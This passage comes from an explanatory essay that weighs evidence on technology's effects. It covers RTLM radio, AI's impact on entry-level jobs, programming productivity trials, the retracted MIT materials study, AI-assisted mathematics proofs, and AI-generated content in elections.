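This estimate partly restored the original charge against RTLM, but attributed a tenth of the violence to the station rather than most of it. In a 2018 article in Civil Wars, Gordon Danning questioned how much anyone can infer about RTLM's influence from where its signal was available. The study also compares villages during a genocide that was already under way, so it can't show whether the genocide would have happened without the station. RTLM probably made the killing worse, but how much worse is still in dispute.

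### How sceptical should a reader be?

*Avoiding Irrelevance*, a preprint about technophobia in psychology, states that early concerns about a technology have repeatedly proved "overinflated and then inaccurate" once most people use it. Leaded petrol is a counterexample, since most of the world's drivers used it for decades and the early concerns were accurate.

Lists of supposedly mistaken fears are also less reliable than they look. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a harmless product or activity. They accepted only four as mistakes. The risk was real in about a third of the cases, and the science was unsettled in another third. Critics had dismissed acid rain as little or no threat to American forests, for example, but a federal research programme found that it had damaged high-altitude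 spruce and fir forests.

Four is too low a figure for false alarms in general, though, because their definition required a government to have acted. That leaves out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which was certainly a false alarm. Their work supports the conclusion that many "debunked" fears were never debunked, but not that false alarms are rare.

When the only evidence for a new claim is that two things happened together, or that users differ from non-users, a reader might reasonably start at about even odds that the technology has some effect of the kind alleged. The chance that the effect is as large as first reported should be perhaps one in four. These are rough judgments, and nobody has measured the true rates, but they fit Mazur's 18 out of 31 and the claims about lead and crime, television, and Rwandan radio, which have shrunk without disappearing.

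How much a reader's starting point matters depends on the evidence that follows. Suppose one reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a technology has a certain harmful effect, and another, because of past false alarms, thinks the chance is 25 per cent. A simple correlation might turn up 80 per cent of the time if the harm is real and, because of confounders, 60 per cent if it isn't. A good natural experiment might find an effect 80 per cent of the time if the harm is real but only 5 per cent if it isn't. The table shows how confident each reader should be after seeing either result.

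| Starting probability | After a simple correlation | After a good natural experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 94% |
| 25% | 31% | 84% |

After seeing the correlation, the two readers still disagree about whether the harm is more likely than not, but the natural experiment should convince both that the harm is real. Mistaken fears in the past are therefore a reason to ask for better evidence, but a weak argument against someone who already has it.

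The same reasoning applies to reassurance. The 1925 committee had only seven months to look for slow damage from leaded petrol, so it would probably have found none whether or not there was any. Its failure to find any was therefore very weak evidence that there was none.

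## Is AI removing entry-level jobs?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within three years many people were blaming AI for young graduates' trouble finding work. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level office jobs within five years. A year later, *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), in the business magazine Fortune, treated the change as a fact, summing up the findings of a group of Stanford economists as "AI is eating entry-level work". But the economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, considered whether AI is causing the changes they found and wrote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that they "cannot yet answer that question definitively".

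### Exposure scores and payroll records

Nobody keeps a record of the jobs AI has taken, so researchers start with the jobs it could affect. They give each occupation an AI exposure score based on its tasks. The Stanford study mainly uses scores based on ratings by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, of how well such a model could do the tasks the US government lists for each occupation. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists proofreaders, programmers and translators among the most exposed workers, and athletes, lorry mechanics and power-line installers among the least.

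A high score does not mean that jobs will disappear. If AI lets a programmer write software twice as fast, companies may employ half as many programmers, or they may employ more because software becomes so cheap that they want more than twice as much of it.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track employment using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Official monthly surveys are too small to give reliable figures for groups such as 23-year-old programmers. The economists rank occupations by exposure to AI and divide them into fifths.

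| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there are now 89. If their employment had also grown by 10 per cent, there would be 110. The study's headline figure of 19 per cent is the difference between 89 and 110, as a share of 110. Firms mostly reduced their numbers of young workers by hiring fewer rather than dismissing more, and basic pay hardly changed.

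The 19 per cent is the gap between young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations and in the others, not the share of young people who lost work. Of every 100 young workers in the sample in 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. By June 2026 there were about 6 fewer in those occupations and about 4 more in the others, so the total had fallen by only 2. A graduate who would have become a programmer but takes a warehouse job counts twice towards the gap, although she is employed, because she reduces one group and enlarges the other. Even so, total employment fell slightly for young workers while it grew in every older age group.

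### Comparing jobs within the same firm

Part of the gap could come from the kinds of firms that employ exposed workers. For example, a software company might lose customers and cut every type of job by 20 per cent, while a builder does well and expands every type by 10 per cent.

| Young workers | Exposed jobs, before | Exposed jobs, after | Other jobs, before | Other jobs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
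| Software company | 90 | 72 | 10 | 8 |
| Builder | 10 | 11 | 90 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 100 | 107 |

Employment in exposed jobs ends up 22 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. But neither firm treated exposed jobs differently, and AI did not cause the gap. Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month avoids this error, because anything that affects the whole firm equally cancels out.

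The first version of the Stanford study, in August 2025, based its headline figure on a comparison of this kind, which showed a relative decline of 13 per cent. In the November 2025 version, the figure was 16 per cent. The latest headline figure, 19 per cent, is the simple gap between occupations, so the three figures together do not show a steadily growing effect. The simple gap did grow, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, but the within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank. After the economists improved how they matched job titles to occupations and added newer data, their original method showed a decline of only about 5 per cent, and a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if there were no effect. For the second most exposed fifth, the decline was about 12 per cent and much less likely to arise by chance. If AI was the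 cause, one would expect the most exposed jobs to suffer most, although these estimates are too imprecise to draw firm conclusions from the order.

Chandar's slides label the results "Correlations, not causal". Comparing jobs within a firm rules out the firm's own troubles as an explanation, but exposed jobs still differ from the rest in many ways. Most obviously, they employ more graduates. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. If something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disruption to their education during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. But generative AI is good at textbook knowledge, so adjusting for education may hide part of its effect, as adjusting for family breakdown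 may have hidden part of television's effect in Jensen's test. The data offer little help in choosing between the two figures, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

The parallel trends assumption is also doubtful. During the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only undid the boom, and the other 17 are why Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect AI.

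### Interest rates

In January 2026, two economists at Google, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, proposed rising interest rates as another cause. In *Looking for the Ladder*, they examined 238 million online job advertisements. Advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then dropped sharply, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, began its fastest series of interest rate rises in forty years. Jobs exposed to AI are concentrated in information, finance and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing.

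They also thought that AI could not have reduced employment so quickly. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023, but the version of ChatGPT that promised companies privacy and security did not go on sale until that August. In the last quarter of the year, fewer than 6 per cent of businesses with at least 250 employees said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services.

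A general fall in hiring can also reduce employment mainly among the young, even if firms aren't singling them out. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. At the end of the year there are no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has lost a quarter of its members. The group aged 26 to 30 is the same size as before, because the 25-year-olds have moved into it. This would happen whether AI or something else caused the fall in hiring, so the decline among young workers doesn't show which it was.

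Google sells AI and presumably has an interest in blaming the Federal Reserve instead, but the dates of the job advertisements are hard to dispute. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), published that February, the Stanford economists reported that the decline in their within-firm comparison became notable only in 2024, and they conceded that at least some of the earlier fall had other causes.

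The researchers did not accept that interest rates explained the rest of the gap. Using earlier estimates of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, they found that jobs exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to rates than other jobs. Construction work, for instance, is hit hard when rates rise but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap almost unchanged. But the estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected software companies.

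The two explanations make different predictions, and some of them are now possible to check.

| | If interest rates were the cause | If AI was the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Spring 2022 | When firms had useful AI tools, in 2023 or later | Advertisements fell from spring 2022, but the gap within firms became notable in 2024 |
| After rates stopped rising | The gap stops growing | The gap grows as AI improves | The gap grew from 15% to 19% in the 11 months to June 2026 |
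| Age | Firms hire fewer people of all ages | Firms mainly hire fewer juniors | Junior and senior advertisements fell together up to August 2025, but only young workers' employment fell well behind |
| Type of AI use | Not clear | Jobs decline where AI replaces people's work | Jobs declined where AI replaces people's work |

Interest rates, or something else that changed in 2022, explain the start of the decline better than AI does, but AI better explains why the gap kept growing after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

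The last row uses data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Young people's employment fell in occupations whose tasks users tend to hand over to Claude completely, and not where they mostly work on a task together with it. This is the study's most direct evidence about how AI might be causing the decline. It is less decisive than it looks, because Iscenko and Curto Millet cite research in which workers with easily automated tasks were also hit harder by rises in interest rates. (That research is the source of the estimates the Stanford economists used to argue the opposite.)

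A third possibility is remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Using data from online profiles, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's records, the link with AI remained and the one with remote work did not. The two teams used nearly the same method, so the disagreement probably comes from the data.

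### Evidence from outside the payroll sample

The firms in the ADP sample are larger than average and may not represent the country. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The figures from the two sources are close for professional, information and financial firms, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ for education, health and public administration, partly because the government changed how it weights the survey. Young people in white-collar industries probably do face a real problem, but the evidence doesn't support applying the 19 per cent to the whole economy.

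In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to detailed official records. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, they found that AI's effect on workers' earnings and hours was almost exactly zero, and that workplaces which adopted it created and destroyed jobs at the same rate as before. Young people's employment fell in Denmark too, but not because of AI. This is good evidence about the first two years or so, but the study dates from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since its data were collected. Comparing workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not would also miss any firm that stopped hiring because it expected to use AI later.

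In an analysis dated 14 October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks American employment, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). This counts against claims of mass displacement but is compatible with the Stanford results. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in exposed jobs. An 11 per cent fall in these young workers' exposed jobs would reduce total employment by at most about 0.6 per cent, which is easy to miss in national figures.

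Unemployment figures have a similar weakness. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 in the least exposed fifth. But official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one is not counted in any occupation.

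Two September 2026 studies of recent graduates seem to disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment that summer compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they had moved into lower-paying industries. Both could be right, because a computer science graduate who works in a café is not unemployed, and losses in a few subjects may barely affect the average for all graduates.

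In November, Goldman Sachs economists said that layoffs had stayed "historically low", despite fears of mass layoffs at the start of the year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). New claims for unemployment benefit were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. Goldman still expects AI to displace more workers from about 2028. The low layoffs refute the more alarming forecasts for 2026, but they are weak evidence about entry-level jobs, because firms can cut those jobs by not recruiting, without laying anyone off.

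### What employers say

Employers increasingly blame AI for job cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI between January and July 2026, about 24 per cent of the total and more than twice the figure for all of 2025 (Human Resources Director, 2026, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*). By the end of November the count had reached 142,393, according to a Chinese news brief on Challenger's figures (中财网, 2026, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*). But total announced cuts fell by 41 per cent over the same 11 months compared with 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

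An employer's stated reason for cutting jobs is weak evidence of the actual cause. Managers can't observe how many people they would have employed without AI. They also have a motive to blame AI, since investors may prefer a company that is automating to one that hired too many people during the pandemic or is losing customers. SIEPR notes that some companies seem to be cutting staff to free up money for AI investments. In those cases AI is a cause of the layoffs, though it has not replaced anyone's work.

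The counts also change much faster than AI's ability to replace people. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. A few large announcements can produce such a jump, and some describe plans that are years away. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes a Challenger executive as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing AI, not just technology companies. This suggests that the explanation is spreading, but the reason could be either that more employers are using AI or that more are blaming it.

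Even if every one of these attributions is correct, they average only about 13,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million people in a typical month. But the count could also greatly understate AI's total effect, because companies do not announce when they decide not to hire graduates.

### What would settle it

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some exposed occupations since about 2024. Its share of the 19 per cent gap could be anything from slight to most of it, and several observations would narrow the range:

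- Interest rates have come down from their peak. If hiring of young people in exposed jobs recovers while AI keeps improving, AI was not the main cause.
- The Google economists' advertisements end in August 2025. If AI is replacing beginners, advertisements for junior jobs should since have fallen further than those for senior jobs in the same occupations.
- Within firms, the decline should be largest in the most exposed jobs and should appear in other payroll records, not only ADP's.
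- Complete employment records with everyone's age and occupation would show whether young people have left exposed work or moved to small firms that the ADP sample misses.
- The best test of cause would be a natural experiment in which some firms happened to get AI tools earlier than similar firms. Simply comparing firms that buy AI with firms that don't is not enough. SIEPR cites a study in which employment grew by 10 per cent in the two years after firms adopted AI, but firms that are already growing may be more likely to buy it.

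A recession would make the evidence harder to interpret. Goldman's economists expect AI to displace workers mainly during downturns, as earlier kinds of automation did. But firms also stop hiring beginners in recessions when no new technology is involved, so a sudden collapse in entry-level jobs during a recession could be dramatic but unreliable evidence that AI is removing them.

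## Have early verdicts on AI's effects on productivity, science and elections changed?

The argument about AI and entry-level jobs is still open, but researchers have already tested and revised some narrower claims about AI. The quickest revision has been in programming. In 2025 a careful experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower. By early 2026 the organisation that ran it thought AI was probably making them faster, but had trouble measuring by how much because it struggled to find enough programmers willing to work without AI.

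### Slower, but feeling faster

The first large trials were encouraging. Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company gave randomly chosen programmers a tool that suggests code as they type. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the three trials, which covered 4,867 people, and estimated that programmers with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

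*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) later found, by contrast, that AI made tasks take 19 per cent longer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the study with 16 developers. They listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20 per cent.

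The sample of sixteen developers was small, and the margin of error ran from 2 to 39 per cent slower. But these developers were experts judging their own work, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

Both results could be right. METR's developers already knew their projects well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, so an AI tool could help them less. Becker and colleagues also said that later models might speed up developers even in this setting.

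### When developers refuse to be the control group

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced completion time by 18 per cent for the ten developers who returned from the first study and by 4 per cent for the newcomers, but both margins of error include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

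Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 per cent of the time on seven of them and 80 per cent on the other three, an average of 27.5 per cent. If the developer keeps those three out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5 per cent, however carefully they randomise the rest. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates because the keenest AI users stayed away from its experiment. A technology's keenest users usually have the opposite effect, making it look better than it is.

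The original finding of a 19 per cent slowdown may still be correct for the tools of February to June 2025, but it no longer describes AI in general because the tools have changed so much. In programming, AI went from finishing a line of code to carrying out whole assignments in about four years. Lead in petrol, by contrast, did the same damage in 1970 as in 1930, so an old study of it stayed relevant. An estimate of AI's effect should include a date, because anyone who quotes it without one is making a claim that the study did not test.

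### The company that doubled its output

Two studies in 2026 measured how much programmers produced instead of how long they took. In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

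In that comparison, everything that changed at the company counts as an effect of AI. But the developers had started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer with coworkers whose use of AI did not change in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two newer methods, designed for cases where people adopt a technology at different times, put the average effect of adoption at only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these two figures are too low, because the methods attribute much of the steep rise in early 2026 to general changes over that period instead of AI.

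The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Much of the extra work fell to reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and AI reviewed most of the rest. The company did not have to undo a larger share of the changes, but with less human review, some faults may not have been found yet.

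The study also helps to explain METR's first result, which came from developers working on mature projects. AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

### Much more code, a little more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, AI agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

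| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects they worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Someone could report that AI has increased programmers' output seventeenfold or by 30 per cent, depending on which row of the table they cite. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and release it, and writing code faster does little to speed up those steps.

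Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by a number called the elasticity of substitution. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25 for AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model, with equal weights assumed for illustration, is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and an unlimited amount would get it no higher than that unless people also did more of the remaining work.

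The effect on users is smaller still. Since mid-2025 more new apps have appeared in the big app stores, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or people are slow to find the good ones. Their data also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

The 30 per cent figure could also become outdated, because bottlenecks ease when AI takes over more of the later stages, as it did with review at the company He and colleagues studied. That doesn't show that AI can do those stages well.

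### The computer age and the productivity statistics

Computers are a famous precedent for a widely used technology whose effects were hard to measure. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had grown by only about 1.5 per cent a year since the early 1970s, but from 1995 to about 2004 it grew at nearly twice that rate. It was therefore probably too early in 1987 to conclude that computers did nothing for productivity.

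Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. It buys computers and takes 10 workers off production to redesign how everyone works. Official statistics record a 10 per cent fall in productivity, because the firm now makes 90 units with the same 100 workers, although the ten are building something valuable. When they return to production, the firm makes 115 units. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. The statistics understate productivity in the early years because they leave out the redesign, and overstate it later because they count the benefits of the redesign but not the investment that produced them. After adding an estimate of this hidden investment related to computers and software, the economists put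 American productivity in 2017 almost 16 per cent above the official figure.

There is good evidence that firms had to reorganise before computers made them more productive, but the J-curve is a more ambitious claim and is open to several objections. Computers were such a small part of firms' equipment in the 1980s that nobody should have expected a large effect on productivity, with or without hidden investment. Robert Gordon argued that much of the productivity improvement in the late 1990s came from making computers, not from using them. In 2014 Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and others excluded computer makers and found little sign that productivity had grown faster among manufacturers that used computers heavily than among the rest. The estimate of hidden investment also relies on share prices, so a stock market bubble could be mistaken for a wave of valuable reorganisation.

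The theory is also hard to test if its supporters do not say how long the dip should last, because they can then treat weak productivity figures as evidence of investment and strong ones as evidence of its returns. A disappointing figure for AI in 2026 could reflect a J-curve, or it could mean that AI is doing much less than its sellers hope.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a paper that seemed to settle whether AI speeds up science. He described a randomised trial of an AI tool among 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. According to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist's blog post, he reported that the tool led to 44 per cent more new materials, 39 per cent more patents and 17 per cent more product prototypes. He also reported that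 the best scientists gained most.

Toner-Rodgers's paper on AI was an immediate success. Dugan and Lahart describe in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* how a witness cited it to Congress, Nature highlighted it and the Wall Street Journal pictured him between Acemoglu and Autor, two of MIT's most eminent economists. A week later Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, wrote to both professors with doubts, and they looked into the paper and took the case to the university. In May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had only faked the agreement to use them. Corning and 3M, two of the few American companies that could have run the trial the paper described, told the Journal that they had not run it.

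Statistical sophistication would not have exposed the problem, since the design was exactly what a careful reader would want. Some simpler checks might have:

- Someone could have asked the company, through a contact they had found themselves, whether the trial took place.
- A materials scientist could have read the paper. The blog post points out that it used one measure of novelty for metal alloys, polymers and other materials that are not comparable.
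- Autor and Acemoglu could have compared drafts. In April 2024 the scientists worked in 421 teams, and by September there were 221.
- A reader with a calculator could have checked the tables. One reports an effect of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 and calls it significant at the 1 per cent level. The ratio is 1.86, which falls short even of the 1.96 needed for the usual 5 per cent level.

The last of these shows only carelessness, which also occurs in honest papers. The results were also suspiciously tidy because they gave a clear answer to nearly every question, which real trials of complicated work rarely do.

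This reversal differs from those about television or the pill because no better study replaced the bad one. The 44 per cent figure no longer counts as evidence, so AI's effect on materials research is as uncertain as it would be if Toner-Rodgers had never written the paper.

### Do scientists write more papers with AI?

The findings of an honest study have also been weakened. In 2025 Keigo Kusumegi and others reported in Science that researchers posted many more preprints (papers not yet reviewed by a journal) after they began using AI. The increase ranged from 36 to 60 per cent across three preprint collections, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). Kusumegi's team inferred that each researcher had adopted AI in the first month a detector flagged one of their abstracts.

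Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of choosing the date can show an increase where there is none. Suppose a researcher's output varies by chance around one paper a month, and a detector flags 20 per cent of papers at random. The month before the first flag cannot contain a flagged paper, so it averages 0.8 papers. Later months still average one, so output seems to jump by 25 per cent (1 ÷ 0.8).

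They then repeated the analysis with real papers and deliberately meaningless signs of "adoption".

| What counted as starting to use AI | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|
| The AI detector flags an abstract | 43% |
| An abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% |
| A random flag | 35% |
| The AI detector flags an abstract before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the problem was real but denied that it explained everything. When they set the random flags to appear as often as the detector's, the detector still gave a rise about 13 per cent larger than the random flags did. A deliberately cautious comparison gave 7 per cent. The best-supported figure has therefore shrunk a good deal. The team does not claim that AI caused either difference, since researchers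 who take up AI may have been about to write more anyway.

A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence about a much smaller question. In 2024, Wang, Liang and colleagues emailed AI-written feedback on about half of 31,000 preprints to the researchers who wrote them (*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, 2026). Those researchers posted 12.55 per cent more revisions over the next month than researchers who were not sent feedback, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers. Many may never have opened the email, so the effect on those who read the feedback was probably larger.

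### Proofs that need no control group

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent programs had checked the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

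We can know that the theorem is true without a control group, and since mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years, it is hard to believe they would have done so that same month without AI. It is less clear how to divide the credit between Claude and Alpöge, because he guided the work for months. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) also mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October, and human guidance can explain much less there because most of them came from a single prompt.

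Someone who concluded from the MIT affair that AI does nothing for science would therefore have been badly wrong. But the proofs don't make Toner-Rodgers's figures more credible, because a computer can check a proof in a day, whereas a laboratory has to make a new alloy and test it.

The effect on mathematics as a whole is also harder to measure than the effect on one theorem. Mathematicians posted unusually many preprints in 2026. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) compares the number with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison data that had closely tracked mathematics until then, and finds that the two diverged only that year. The timing is consistent with AI being the cause. The share of mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed substantial use of AI also rose, from about 1 per cent in March to 14 per cent in August, according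 to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). But authors may have become more willing to disclose their use, and the extra preprints may not add mathematics worth reading.

### The elections that deepfakes did not decide

Before the 2024 American presidential election, experts warned of a flood of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that it was supposed to be the "first AI election". Reviews of that year's elections found little sign of the predicted damage. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 cases of political AI content from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. People could have made most of the rest cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election misinformation its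 fact-checkers identified.

These reviews counted fakes but did not measure their effect on votes. Still, the fakes were rare and so are unlikely to have had a large effect, which means the prediction that deepfakes would decide the 2024 elections has failed.

Experiments published in late 2025 raised a different worry, that chatbots could sway voters through conversation. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in Nature that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points towards him, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of around 10 points. In Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were most persuasive when their answers contained many factual claims, and that the most persuasive chatbots tended to be less accurate.

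This does not overturn the reviews of 2024. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, and few voters would seek out one that a campaign had instructed to change their vote. More voters ask ordinary AI assistants. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which one American voter in five planned to use AI to research a contest on their ballot. If a fifth of voters did so, and the answers led 2 per cent of them to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 0.8 percentage points (0.20 × 0.02 × 2). That could decide a close race and would be almost impossible to detect in the results. But the margin would move that much only if the assistants consistently favoured the same side, and nobody has shown that they do.

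By the 2026 midterms, AI adverts were no longer rare. Xinhua reports that researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 of them by October, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The true total was almost certainly higher. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests in which popular chatbots argued against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, even their own. Iranian operatives also used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small news outlets. These findings show what people can make and publish, but they don't show how anyone voted.

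The verdict after the election was that AI-generated political adverts had failed. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that after heavy losses, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas.

The losses are poor evidence of whether the adverts worked. The president's party usually does badly in midterms whatever adverts it runs, and most of these adverts came from Republican campaigns (Walker, 2026, *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*). Campaigns may also attack hardest where they are already in trouble, which would make the attacks look useless even if they worked. A targeted candidate who wins by five points might have won by six without the deepfakes,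 or by four if the deepfakes annoyed more people than they convinced.

The best guess is still that AI has a small effect on elections. The 2020 experiment that removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds found no detectable change in turnout or opinions, and there is no obvious reason why AI should make adverts far more persuasive. But this guess is inferred from older adverts. Researchers who met just before the midterms had not settled how effective AI is in campaigns (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*), and an election result cannot show how effective it was.

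## Can a single death or crime be attributed to an AI system?

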